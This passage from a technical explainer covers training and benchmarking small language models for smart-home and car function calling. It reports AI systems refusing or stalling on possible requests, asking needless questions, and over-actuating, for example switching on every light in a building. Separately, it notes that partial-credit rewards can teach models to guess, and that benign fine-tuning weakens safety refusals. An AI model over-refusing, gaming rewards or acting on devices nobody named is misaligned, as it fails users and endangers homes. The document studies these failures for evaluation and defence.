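 "devices": ["living_room_lamp", "bedroom_lamp", "loft_lamp"],
 "request": "dim the living room lamp to 50%",
 "output": {"name": "set_brightness",
            "arguments": {"device": "living_room_lamp", "level": 50}}}
```

At each position in the output, the training software looks up the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce

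loss = −Σ ln p(correct token | prompt, earlier correct tokens)

If the model gives the number 50 a probability of 0.30, that token adds −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, it adds only 0.05. The last token marks the end of the output, so the model also learns to stop. During this training, the model always continues from a correct beginning, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

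Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million parameters. With a rank of 8, LoRA's matrices B and A together have 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768, less than 1% as many. In *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling*, Khiabani, Atif and colleagues (2025) tried both LoRA and full fine-tuning on models for Mercedes-Benz cars. The model with 2.8 billion parameters got 88% of calls exactly right with either method. The model with 1.8 billion got 86% with LoRA and 84% with full fine-tuning.

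In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) helps to train a smaller one (the student). The simplest way is to have the teacher write examples for supervised fine-tuning. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than a single answer. If the user asks for a lamp to be "a bit dimmer" than 50%, a written example might give only 40. The teacher's probabilities can show that 35 would also be reasonable and 5 would not. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the output itself, and training reduces the gap between the two models at each token:

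gap = Σ p_student(t) × ln(p_student(t) / p_teacher(t)), summed over possible tokens t

The gap is zero when the models agree. Because the student writes the beginning of each output, it also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

Preference training uses pairs of outputs. For the lamp, the better output could be the correct call, and the worse one the same call followed by another that unlocks the door. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself:

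loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(better) / p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a difference affects the training. The loss falls when the better output gains probability relative to the worse one.

The worse outputs should resemble mistakes that the model makes. In *TinyLLM*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) took good outputs from an existing dataset and had TinyLlama write the bad ones. TinyLlama did very badly in Shahriar and Mastoi's test of function calls, so its mistakes may be too obvious to teach a better model much. Sber, a Russian bank and technology company, generated pairs from the behaviour of an earlier version of the model it was training, as described in *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*.

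In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own outputs and a program scores them. The program might check that a text has fewer than 50 words, or compare a function call with the expected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an objective that amounts to maximising

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term discourages large changes to the model. According to the guide, the method's weakness is that an incorrect output can pass the check. A program that checks only for the brightness call would reward an output that also unlocks the door, so it has to compare the whole list of calls.

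One widely used method, GRPO, has the model attempt each request several times and compares each score with the average. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. If all four fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them, which is likely to happen more often with a small model.

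*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three ways of scoring answers when training Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a search tool. Training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7% on average. Rewarding only exact answers worked worst in all three repetitions, even when the test counted only exact answers. Partial credit worked better, possibly because scores then differed more between attempts, though the experiment did not establish the cause.

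Partial credit can train a model to guess which device the user means instead of asking. Suppose a scoring program gives one third of a point each for the correct function, device and level. A call that dims the wrong lamp to the requested 50% would score two thirds, while a question to the user would score nothing. The program should therefore score a call to the wrong device below a sensible question.

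### The recipe for LFM2.5-2.6B

Liquid AI pretrained LFM2.5-2.6B on about 34 trillion tokens, then extended the length of text it can process to 128,000 tokens. Four further stages turned it into a model that can operate other software:

1. Two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, mostly on examples of function calls, web searches and longer tasks.
2. Training of specialist teachers, one for each domain, such as mathematics, code or tool use.
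3. On-policy distillation of all the teachers into one student.
4. Reinforcement learning on tasks of several turns, inside the programs that would run the model.

In the last stage, the model attempts tasks through existing agent programs, such as OpenClaw, in an isolated environment. The agent program sends each prompt through a proxy, which records the tokens the model writes in response. The training software uses these records and the rewards to update the model, which then attempts more tasks. The agent programs need no modification, so the model trains with the same prompts and functions it will have in use. A developer could train a home assistant the same way in a simulated home.

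Liquid AI's recipe has no separate preference stage, and its announcement gives no scores for the individual stages, so the contribution of each is unknown. Pyatkin and colleagues' results for Tülu 3 are better evidence that training after supervised fine-tuning helps. Preference training and program-checked rewards more than doubled the model's score on unfamiliar constraints. But training on long tasks has clear limits at this size, since LFM2.5-2.6B still fails almost all the banking tasks in τ³-Bench.

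### Writing examples from function definitions

Few developers have thousands of recorded requests for functions they have just written, but they can give the function definitions to a large model and have it invent requests. Khiabani and colleagues produced 25,000 examples this way, spread evenly across a car's functions. They included some common questions from real users in the prompt to make the requests sound natural, and they removed duplicates.

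Developers can also build training data by starting from the commands. In *SCENIC*, Hu, Lang and Mai (2026) listed the locations, devices and actions that a Chinese smart home allowed, and combined them into valid commands. They then generated direct, indirect and reworded requests for each command. Their training set has 9,772 requests for 1,411 commands, or about seven wordings per command. This method guarantees that the commands are valid, but a generated request may still differ slightly in meaning from its command.

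Developers can build a training set from a small amount of human writing. According to its page, *distil home assistant qwen3*, a home-control model with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on thousands of examples that a teacher model with 120 billion parameters expanded from 50 handwritten conversations. Synthetic requests tend to be tidier than speech, so a developer should add pauses, corrections and recognition errors if the model will receive transcripts.

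#### Hidden names and special tokens

Training can teach a model to rely on a function's name and ignore its description. If every training example calls the lamp function `set_brightness`, the model may fail when another developer calls it `dim_light`. In 2024, *Hammer* introduced function masking, which replaces the names with arbitrary strings during training. The lamp function might appear as `f_83` in one example and `q_17` in another, so the model has to use the description to choose the right function. This approach suits assistants that receive their function definitions in the prompt, as FunctionGemma and most newer models do.

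The 2024 Octopus models represented each function with a special token and learned what the function did during fine-tuning, so the prompt no longer needed the function definitions. According to *On-Device Language Models* (2024), this shortened the prompt by 95%, and a 2-billion-parameter Octopus model completed a call in 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on an ordinary Android phone. The Octopus project also used output masks to block invalid tokens, an early form of constrained decoding.

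Khiabani and colleagues adopted the special tokens in 2025, defining eight for functions such as seat heating and ambient light. Special tokens suit a car because every car of one model has the same seats and windows. In a home, the prompt still has to list the devices, so special tokens shorten it less. Each new function also requires a new token and more training. Newer home assistants therefore tend to read function definitions from the prompt.

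#### Requests that no function can fulfil

A model that sees only successful calls in training may learn that every request needs one. The training set therefore also needs examples in which the correct output contains no call. For a lamp that does not exist, one could look like this:

```
{"functions": ["set_brightness"],
 "devices": ["living_room_lamp", "bedroom_lamp", "loft_lamp"],
 "request": "dim the kitchen lamp to 50%",
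 "output": "I can't find a kitchen lamp. Which lamp do you mean?"}
```

A second example should contain the same request, a device list that includes a kitchen lamp, and a function call as the output. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse any request about a kitchen, regardless of the list.

Khiabani and colleagues added 500 impossible requests, such as "Can you teleport the car to Hawaii?", to their 25,000 ordinary ones, making up about 2% of the total. Such requests are easy to recognise, whereas a request for a kitchen lamp that doesn't exist differs from a valid one by a single word. Hu and colleagues created invalid requests that resemble valid ones, but did not use them in their reported training runs or include any in their test. The *distil home assistant qwen3* model can call the function `intent_unclear` to respond to a confusing request without operating a device.

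### How much specialised training helps

Fine-tuning raised FunctionGemma's accuracy on seven phone functions, such as turning on the flashlight or creating a calendar event, from 58% to 85% on examples kept out of training, according to Google DeepMind. That is a large gain for a model with 270 million parameters, but the fine-tuned model still got about one request in seven wrong.

A narrower task can bring higher scores. The model in *distil home assistant qwen3* has only six functions and gets 96.7% of its calls right. A version of FunctionGemma from the same company also reached 96.7% and scored higher than its 120-billion-parameter teacher model, according to its page, *Distil-Home-Assistant-FunctionGemma*. But one of the six functions locks doors, so even rare mistakes can matter.

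Hu and colleagues trained three Chinese models, each with under 0.2 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models got between 0% and 1.5% of 200 test requests exactly right. Afterwards they got 85.5%, 95% and 99%. Every command in the test was also a correct output in the training set, so these figures measure how well the models recognise new wordings of known commands, not whether they could produce a command they had never seen.

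The Mercedes-Benz study best separates skill at calling functions from general knowledge. Khiabani and colleagues took Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and removed layers to get 2.8 billion, then narrowed the remaining layers to get 1.8 billion. They retrained the smaller models on general text and instructions before teaching them the car's functions. Before the function training, the original model scored 70% on the MMLU exam and the smaller ones scored 56% and 42%. After it, the three models, from largest to smallest, got 86%, 88% and 84% to 86% of the calls exactly right. Removing half the parameters lowered the exam score a lot but hardly changed accuracy on a fixed set of functions.

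The car model can also interpret indirect requests. It turned up the fan in response to "It's stuffy here, can you do something?" Khiabani and colleagues report 75% accuracy for the existing production system but do not say whether it was tested on the same requests, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than it looks.

#### A home model with 129 million parameters

In November 2026, Sber released GigaEdge, a model for home control that has about half as many parameters as FunctionGemma. VerKo (2026) reported in *Умный дом своими руками* that the model takes up about 70 MB after compression and that Sber already uses the technology in its smart speakers. The model can follow requests such as turning off every light except the one in the kitchen, and it asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

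The next table shows average scores from 1 to 5 on six Russian home-control tests. The figures come from the model's download page, as reproduced in Local Model Watch's *「GigaEdge-LLM」スマートホーム特化の129M言語モデル* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | 4.32 | 4.52 |
| GigaEdge | 129 million | 4.24 | Not applicable |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.0 billion | 4.17 | 4.60 |
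| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 3.72 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.3 billion | 3.16 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.87 billion | 2.40 | 2.15 |

Without reasoning, GigaEdge performs about as well as a general model with 62 times as many parameters. It writes 26 tokens per turn, compared with 56 to 310 for the other models. The developer ran these tests itself, in the language and domain it built the model for, so they show what specialisation can achieve in favourable conditions. Local Model Watch lists the information about the release as unconfirmed.

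Part of the saving comes from the vocabulary. GigaEdge's embedding table covers only 8,448 tokens, with 640 numbers for each:

8,448 × 640 ≈ 5.4 million parameters

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting another small model's vocabulary from about 151,000 tokens to 64,000. With all 151,000 tokens, GigaEdge's embedding table would need about 97 million parameters, three quarters as many as the whole model has now.

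#### Comparing training methods

Haque and colleagues conclude in *TinyLLM* that supervised fine-tuning alone brings limited gains and that combining it with reinforcement learning works best. Their evidence can't establish this because they compared finished models from different developers, which differ in size and data as well as training method. They also report no scores for the DPO run they completed themselves.

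Their results are still useful for comparing general models with specialised ones. The table shows percentages from the Berkeley leaderboard for Alibaba's general Qwen3 models and for three built for function calling: two from Salesforce's xLAM-2 family and TinyAgent (2024). "Correctly no call" is the share of unsuitable requests for which the model made no call.

| Model | Single-turn calls | Correctly no call | Several turns |
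|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.5 | 87.1 | 16.9 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 83.0 | 68.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.9 | 85.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.0 | 82.1 | 1.4 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 68.8 | 63.8 | 35.3 |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The xLAM-2 models do far better in multi-turn conversations, where the 1-billion-parameter version scores twice as high as Qwen3-4B. They are worse at recognising when no function applies, and make a call in about a third of those cases. In a home assistant, this could cause more over-actuation. TinyAgent's perfect score in the same column means little, because the model got no calls right in any category. It may have learned an output format that the test doesn't accept.

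### Examples in the prompt or fine-tuning?

A developer can also put a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. In *Small Models, Big Tasks*, Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues (2025) compared this with fine-tuning on five models from 2023 and 2024. Of 60,000 requests covering many fields, they used 55,000 for fine-tuning with LoRA and 5,000 for testing. The table gives the percentage of requests for which every call was right. The last row comes from a separate test of 100 requests on phone hardware, with the model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

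| Model | No examples | Three examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 4.7 | 46.8 | 80.7 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 83.3 |
| Stable Code 3B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on a phone | 30 | 40 | 32 |

Fine-tuning worked much better than examples in the prompt for the two models that learned the task. It also made DeepSeek-Coder more resistant to noise. When Kavathekar and colleagues added a string of random characters to each request, the model's score fell 13 points with examples in the prompt but only 2 after fine-tuning.

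Three models remained at zero because none of their output was valid JSON. It is surprising that 55,000 examples failed to teach them a format, especially since smaller models in other studies learned one from fewer than 10,000. A fault in the training set-up could explain this, for instance if the models never learned to produce the token that ends an output. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that these models can't learn function calling.

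Fine-tuning raised DeepSeek-Coder to 80.7% on a server, but on the phone the tuned model got only 32% right, 8 points below the untuned model with three examples. With 100 requests, that 8-point gap could be chance, but the drop of almost 50 points from the server score could not. Storing the model at 4 bits may have contributed to the drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because the untuned model without examples did much better on the phone than on the server. GigaEdge also scored the same at 4 bits as at 16, and Khiabani and colleagues measured their accuracy of 84% to 88% at 4 bits. Developers should test the compressed model in the software that will run it, because accuracy may fall after conversion.

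### What specialisation costs

#### New functions

A specialised model may handle a new lamp but not a new kind of device. Distil Labs' *Distil-Home-Assistant-FunctionGemma* (2025) covers six functions and a temperature range of 60 to 80°F, so it doesn't suit an owner who wants to leave the heating at 50°F while away. GigaEdge can connect to devices from different manufacturers through the Model Context Protocol without retraining, but it was trained on 28 types of device, and its published scores don't show how well it handles others. Sber also left music, timers, alarms and questions about the date out of GigaEdge, though many people expect these from a voice assistant. A product that needs them has to use other software for those requests.

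#### Other languages

Distil Labs trained its home models only on English, and GigaEdge works mainly in Russian. Adding another language to GigaEdge later is hard because its small vocabulary has few tokens for that language's words. FunctionGemma kept a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The developer Sky-Kim's *functiongemma-270m-finetune* gives a recipe for training it on Korean and English home commands together.

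A model that knows several languages can get worse at some of them during further training. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) measured this while adding tokens to an existing model. With an unsuitable mix of training data, scores on mathematics problems in Spanish, French and German were 44 to 61 points lower than with a good mix. The drop was smaller in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The experiment did not involve function calls, so its figures can't be used to predict the loss for a home model, but they are a good reason to test every language again after fine-tuning.

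#### Ordinary conversation

Training on function calls did little measurable harm to the general abilities of Khiabani and colleagues' models. In the 4-bit versions, MMLU scores changed by less than half a point after training, and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, fell by 1 to 3 points. The MMLU result is less reassuring than it seems because the models already scored only 31% to 35% in this format, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so the scores had little room to fall.

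LoRA can limit the damage because it keeps the original parameters frozen. Software can load the added matrices for a device command and remove them for conversation. Switching takes memory and time, and the system has to determine whether each request is a command or conversation.

#### Safety training

Developers usually train general models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can partly undo this training even if the new examples are harmless. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that training on benign data weakened refusals, and that a small amount of harmful data weakened them further. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found the same kind of loss in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and traced it to changes in the internal patterns that represent safety. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a simple classifier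 can still identify harmful requests from the model's internal state, even as the model refuses less often. This suggests that fine-tuning weakens refusal more than the ability to recognise harm.

Both *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* and *RefusalGuard* propose training methods that protect the relevant parts of the model. With RefusalGuard, attacks succeeded about as often as on the original model, and performance on the new task remained competitive. These tests mostly ask a model for harmful text. A home model that can only output one of six function calls has little chance to produce such text, so the loss matters more if the assistant also answers general questions. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is a different skill from declining to unlock a door for a stranger, and a good score on one is weak evidence of the other. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*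 (2025) found that safety test results also become less consistent after fine-tuning, so a developer should repeat the tests several times on the finished model instead of relying on the original model's scores.

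## Choosing the right device and refusing impossible requests

A function call can be valid and still operate the wrong device. Small models make this mistake most often when the home has no device that fits the request. In a test based on two real buildings, Gemma4 E2B acted on 87% of such requests. Qwen3.5 4B never did, but it also ignored most of the requests it should have carried out. The models that did well at both refusing impossible requests and carrying out possible ones had 12 billion parameters or more.

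### From "the lamp" to an identifier

The user says "the lamp", but the function call needs an identifier. The device registry links the two. For the home in the earlier examples, it might contain these entries:

| Identifier | Name | Room | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| `light.living_room_lamp` | Living room lamp | Living room | On, 80% |
| `light.bedroom_lamp` | Bedroom lamp | Bedroom | Off |
| `light.loft_lamp` | Loft lamp | Loft | Off |

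All three devices are lamps, so the name alone doesn't identify which one the user means. "Turn off the lamp" fits only the living room lamp, because the other two are already off. The assistant can also consider which room's microphone picked up the request and which device the user mentioned last. If these clues conflict or don't identify one lamp, it has to ask the user.

Some requests need more than a match between a phrase and a name:

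| Difficulty | Example | What the assistant has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names | "Turn off the light", in a home with two | Which light, or that it should ask |
| Group | "Turn off every light except the hall light" | The full list of lights, minus one |
| Absent device | "Dim the kitchen lamp", in a home without one | That it should not act |
| Indirect request | "It's dark in here" | The room, the device and the setting |
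| Condition | "When the dishwasher finishes, turn off the kitchen lights" | When that will be, and what to do then |
| Delay | "Turn off the humidifier in ten minutes" | The time at which to act |

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, gave some of these cases to three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their example home had a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. When asked to "turn off the light", all three models turned off the one in the living room, although the request could also have meant the balcony light. When asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist, the two smaller models changed the living room thermostat instead. The largest wrote a call to an invented device, which is the least harmful of the three answers because software would reject it. The test used older models and only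 seven requests, so it illustrates these errors but does not show how common they are.

A request that covers several devices gives the model more chances to make a mistake. *SMH-Bench*, a benchmark from June 2026, includes the request "Set all lights whose brightness is above 80% to 40%", which fails if the model misses one light or changes one it shouldn't. With a description of the whole home in the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B completed 69% of the benchmark's requests for one device but only 36% of those for several. A developer can avoid some of these errors by giving the model a function that accepts a room and a condition, so that ordinary software picks the lights.

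An assistant can use the current state of the devices to work out what an indirect or incomplete request means. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a driver made an ambiguous request for headlights when the low beams were already on. The baseline assistant switched on the low beams again and reported success. The improved assistant checked their state first, inferred that the driver meant the high beams, and turned those on.

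### Nine models and two real buildings

Kasnesis and colleagues measured how often models choose the right device, using the real device registries of a household and an office. Both buildings run Home Assistant with Wactorz, an open-source system that uses language models for building automation. The researchers wrote 116 device requests, 77 possible and 39 impossible. Some impossible requests named a device that only the other building had, some named a device that neither had, and some used a plausible name close to that of a real device.

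Each model answered every request once, with greedy decoding. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the expected calls. For an impossible request, the correct answer was an empty list.

A single accuracy score mixes two abilities, so it helps to report two rates:

correct execution = possible requests answered with exactly the right calls / all possible requests

over-actuation = impossible requests answered with at least one call / all impossible requests

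The next table gives both as percentages. Some rates are calculated from scores for groups of requests, and are shown as a range where those scores don't determine an exact figure.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct execution | Over-actuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1 | 76.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0 | 77.9 | 87.2 |
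| Gemma4 E4B | 81.9 | 81–86 | 15–26 |
| Gemma4 12B | 95.7 | 95–96 | 3–5 |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.8 | 92–94 | 0–3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.5 0.8B shows why accuracy is a poor measure. It returned the same empty list for all 116 requests, which happens to be the right answer for the 39 impossible ones:

39 / 116 = 33.6%

The model's over-actuation rate is zero only because it never operated a device. It produced varied output on the study's other tasks. The long device list or the need for an exact identifier may have kept it from operating devices, but it isn't possible to tell which from the study.

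Qwen3.5 2B acted on 26 of the 39 impossible requests. Qwen3.5 4B refused all 39, but it also returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible ones. It got 20 of the other 21 right. In a home, the 2B model would sometimes operate devices nobody had mentioned, while the 4B model would usually do nothing, even when the request was possible.

Accuracy also depends on how many impossible requests the test contains. If q is their share,

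accuracy = (1 − q) × correct execution + q × (1 − over-actuation)

About a third of the requests in this test were impossible, and Gemma4 E2B scored 56.0% against 50.9% for Qwen3.5 4B. If only one request in 50 were impossible, their scores would be about 77% and 27%, but Gemma4 E2B's over-actuation rate would still be 87.2%. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, it would operate a device in response to an impossible request about once every three days.

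The system prompt contained an instruction never to substitute a different device and a warning that acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing. It also included an example in which the user asks to turn off a TV that the home doesn't have and the correct output is an empty list. Gemma4 E2B substituted other devices anyway. Qwen3.5 4B may have applied the warning too broadly, but the researchers did not try other prompts.

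The building also affected the results. The test included 12 comparable impossible requests for each building's device registry, not counting requests for devices that only the other building had. Qwen3.5 2B got all 12 wrong with one registry and 3 wrong with the other. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that refuses correctly in one home will do so in another.

Models were also less accurate when a request described a device instead of naming it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly handled all six requests that named the device, five of the eight that described it (such as "the lamp on the small table"), and two of the five that gave only its location. These groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a device registry may not record what a lamp stands on.

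The comparison between Gemma and Qwen is flawed because all the local models were stored at 4 bits per parameter, but only the Gemma models had been trained for that format. Some of Qwen's errors may therefore come from this quantisation.

Kasnesis and colleagues then tried the system in one of the buildings, with one person judging the results. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 25 of 26 direct requests correctly and the local model handled 24, close to what the first test had predicted. One conditional request was to turn on the living room lights when the door opened, but the building had no sensor on that door. The systems with local models correctly said so. The system that used Claude for every step switched on every light in the house, although Claude had shown no over-actuation in the fixed test.

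### Why valid names are not enough

Constrained decoding can limit the model to identifiers in the device registry, but it would not have stopped most of the wrongful calls in this test. The nine models wrote 70 calls in response to impossible requests, and 53 of them (76%) named a device in the registry.

It would have blocked the other 17 as written, but the model would then have had to name a real device or return an empty list, and allowing an empty list doesn't ensure that the model will return one.

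Looking up the identifier afterwards has the same limit. It catches an invented device, such as Qwen2.5 7B's bedroom air conditioner, but not a real lamp chosen in place of a missing TV. The model could also write down the user's name for the device next to the identifier it chose, so that software can compare the two. This would catch the lamp, but a simple comparison would also reject some correct matches, such as "lounge" for "living room".

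### Larger tests in simulated homes

Two real buildings can't represent every home. For *HomeBench* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues built 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each and had GPT-3.5 write more than 170,000 instructions for them. Each instruction involves one to ten devices and can be possible, impossible or a mixture. The prompt, which *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces, instructs the model to output `error_input` for anything impossible.

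The next table shows the percentage of single-device instructions that models got right, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Possible, no examples | Possible, four examples | Impossible, no examples | Impossible, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.1 | 68.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.3 | 77.2 | 14.0 | 69.3 |
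| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.9 | 82.3 | 11.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 87.1 |
| o3-mini | 27.6 | 83.8 | 45.4 | 88.4 |

Without examples, the two smallest models in the table almost never refused. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because with examples Qwen2.5-32B refused correctly about twice as often as the 72B version. The Wactorz study found the same kind of reversal between the much newer Qwen3.5 2B and 4B.

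HomeBench's overall score has the weakness that Qwen3.5 0.8B exposed. A program that always printed `error_input` would score 39%, because impossible instructions for a single device make up 39% of the test set. That is higher than 10 of the 13 models scored when Li and colleagues tested them without examples in the prompt.

Some of the failures had little to do with choosing a device. About a third of GPT-4o's errors were formatting errors that constrained decoding would prevent, such as quotation marks around a mode's name. Others were needless refusals. GPT-4o once refused to set a bedroom light to 50%, apparently because the light was off.

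Instructions for several devices were generally harder. When every action was impossible, 11 of the 13 models got none of these instructions right without examples. With examples, o1-mini did best, getting 79.2% right. Mixed instructions, in which only some of the actions are possible, remained difficult even with examples, and the best model, o3-mini, got 38.5% right.

#### Indirect requests and delays

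HomeBench compares the model's calls with a fixed answer. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates what happens in the home after each call, including gradual changes in temperature and humidity. Half of its 600 tasks are impossible. The models don't get a full description of the home and have to look up rooms and devices through function calls.

The next table gives success rates for four models. The third column covers commands for a device that isn't in the room, which the model should decline, explaining why.

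| Model | Explicit command | Command for absent device | Indirect request | Action after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 88 | 44 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 92 | 80 | 60 |

The small models did much worse on SimuHome than in the Wactorz study. They are older, and SimuHome is a harder test. A model has to issue the device's commands in the right order, and it fails if it skips a required lookup, even if it guesses the right device. These scores are more relevant to assistants that explore a home step by step than to those that receive the device list in the prompt.

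Delayed actions are hard partly because mistakes produce no immediate error. In successful tasks with explicit commands, models often made an invalid call first, then corrected it after reading the error message. But the scheduling function only confirms that it has stored the commands, not that they will work. When Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to check its own schedules for mistakes, it repaired at most 18.5% of the failed ones. When the simulator reported that a scheduled action had failed, the model repaired 56% to 67%, depending on the type of task. Software that checks the device when the timer runs out could report the same failures, but by then the action would already be late.

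*SMH-Bench* found similar weaknesses in newer models. Given a full description of the home, Qwen3.5-4B completed 24% of tasks that involved a time or a condition, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 71%. Small models can still set a simple timer if a developer provides a function for it. For "in ten minutes", the model then only has to supply the number 10, and ordinary software calculates the time.

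*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill, noticing that something in the home is wrong, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 66.1% of single snapshots and 57.8% of longer sequences of events. An assistant that relies on device states to interpret "It's too warm in here" could therefore miss the obvious cause.

### Teaching a model to refuse

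Examples of refusal in the prompt improve results, but less for small models than for larger ones. In HomeBench, four examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on impossible instructions by 55 points, Qwen2.5-7B's by 14 and Llama 3 8B's by 2. Gemma4 E2B over-actuated even though the Wactorz prompt included such an example.

Fine-tuning works better. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HomeBench's 139,000 training instructions, it got more than 80% of single-device instructions right, whether possible or impossible. Its scores were about as high on two kinds of device it had not seen in training. It still got less than 70% right both on mixed instructions and on possible instructions for several devices.

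The training mix may explain part of this success. Impossible single-device instructions made up 39% of HomeBench's training set, compared with about 2% of the Mercedes-Benz data described earlier. HomeBench's impossible instructions also resemble valid ones much more closely than those in the Mercedes-Benz data do.

Training a model to refuse impossible requests can make it somewhat worse at carrying out ordinary ones. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 204 successful task records from GPT-5.1. Its score on commands for absent devices rose from 8% to 30%, while its score on ordinary commands fell from 28% to 24%. Each score is based on 50 tasks, so the fall is only two tasks and may be chance, while the rise is 11 tasks and is less likely to be.

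### Asking a question back

An assistant that can ask "Which lamp do you mean?" doesn't have to choose between guessing and refusing. But it then has to judge when a question is necessary, and models get this wrong in both directions. *SMH-Bench* counted these errors for four large models that had a full description of the home:

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
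|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 would annoy users with needless questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would more often act on a guess. Which is worse depends on the device. If the assistant turns on the wrong lamp, the user can easily switch it off, but turning on an oven in an empty kitchen could be dangerous.

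A model may not ask questions even when it can. Seo and colleagues added a function for asking questions to their test of indirect requests and encouraged GPT-4.1 to call it when unsure. Success rose only from 44% to 50%, and the model asked a question in just 10 of 28 failed tasks.

This result probably understates the value of questions, because unclear wording did not cause many of the failures. GPT-4.1 often dimmed lights gradually over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the brightness before the change was complete. Waiting three seconds before checking would have raised its original score to 62%, a bigger gain than the questions brought.

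An assistant can avoid needless questions by checking the home first. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A language model first compares the request with the current state of the home, classifies it as valid, invalid or mixed, and rejects invalid requests at once. For the rest, the model writes device calls, and ordinary software checks that the room exists and contains the device, and that the device has the requested function.

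Suppose a user in a home without a dehumidifier asks the system to turn on the bedroom lamp, set the kitchen dehumidifier to 50% and lock the front door. The system turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports that it couldn't find the dehumidifier. This is better than rejecting the whole request, which would leave the door unlocked.

Jin and colleagues report that the system rejected 87% of invalid HomeBench instructions and got 58.6% of all instructions exactly right. On a separate set of 50 user-interaction tasks, it raised the share resolved without an unnecessary question from 42.9% to 71.4%. The set is small, so a few tasks account for much of that gain.

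The assistant can also remember the answer to a question. Masood and colleagues' system stores the names users give to devices, such as "the front light" for the light in the hallway, along with preferred settings. In their test, it resolved 75.6% of the requests that depended on earlier turns, compared with 42.5% for a fine-tuned model that had the conversation history in its prompt.

### Shorter lists and smaller choices

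Small models do better when they have fewer devices to choose from. The next table shows how often Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in *SMH-Bench* as homes grew. In one version of the test, the prompt described the whole home. In the other, the prompt gave a basic list of rooms and devices, and the model looked up the details through function calls.

| Average number of devices | Full description | Details looked up |
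|---|---|---|
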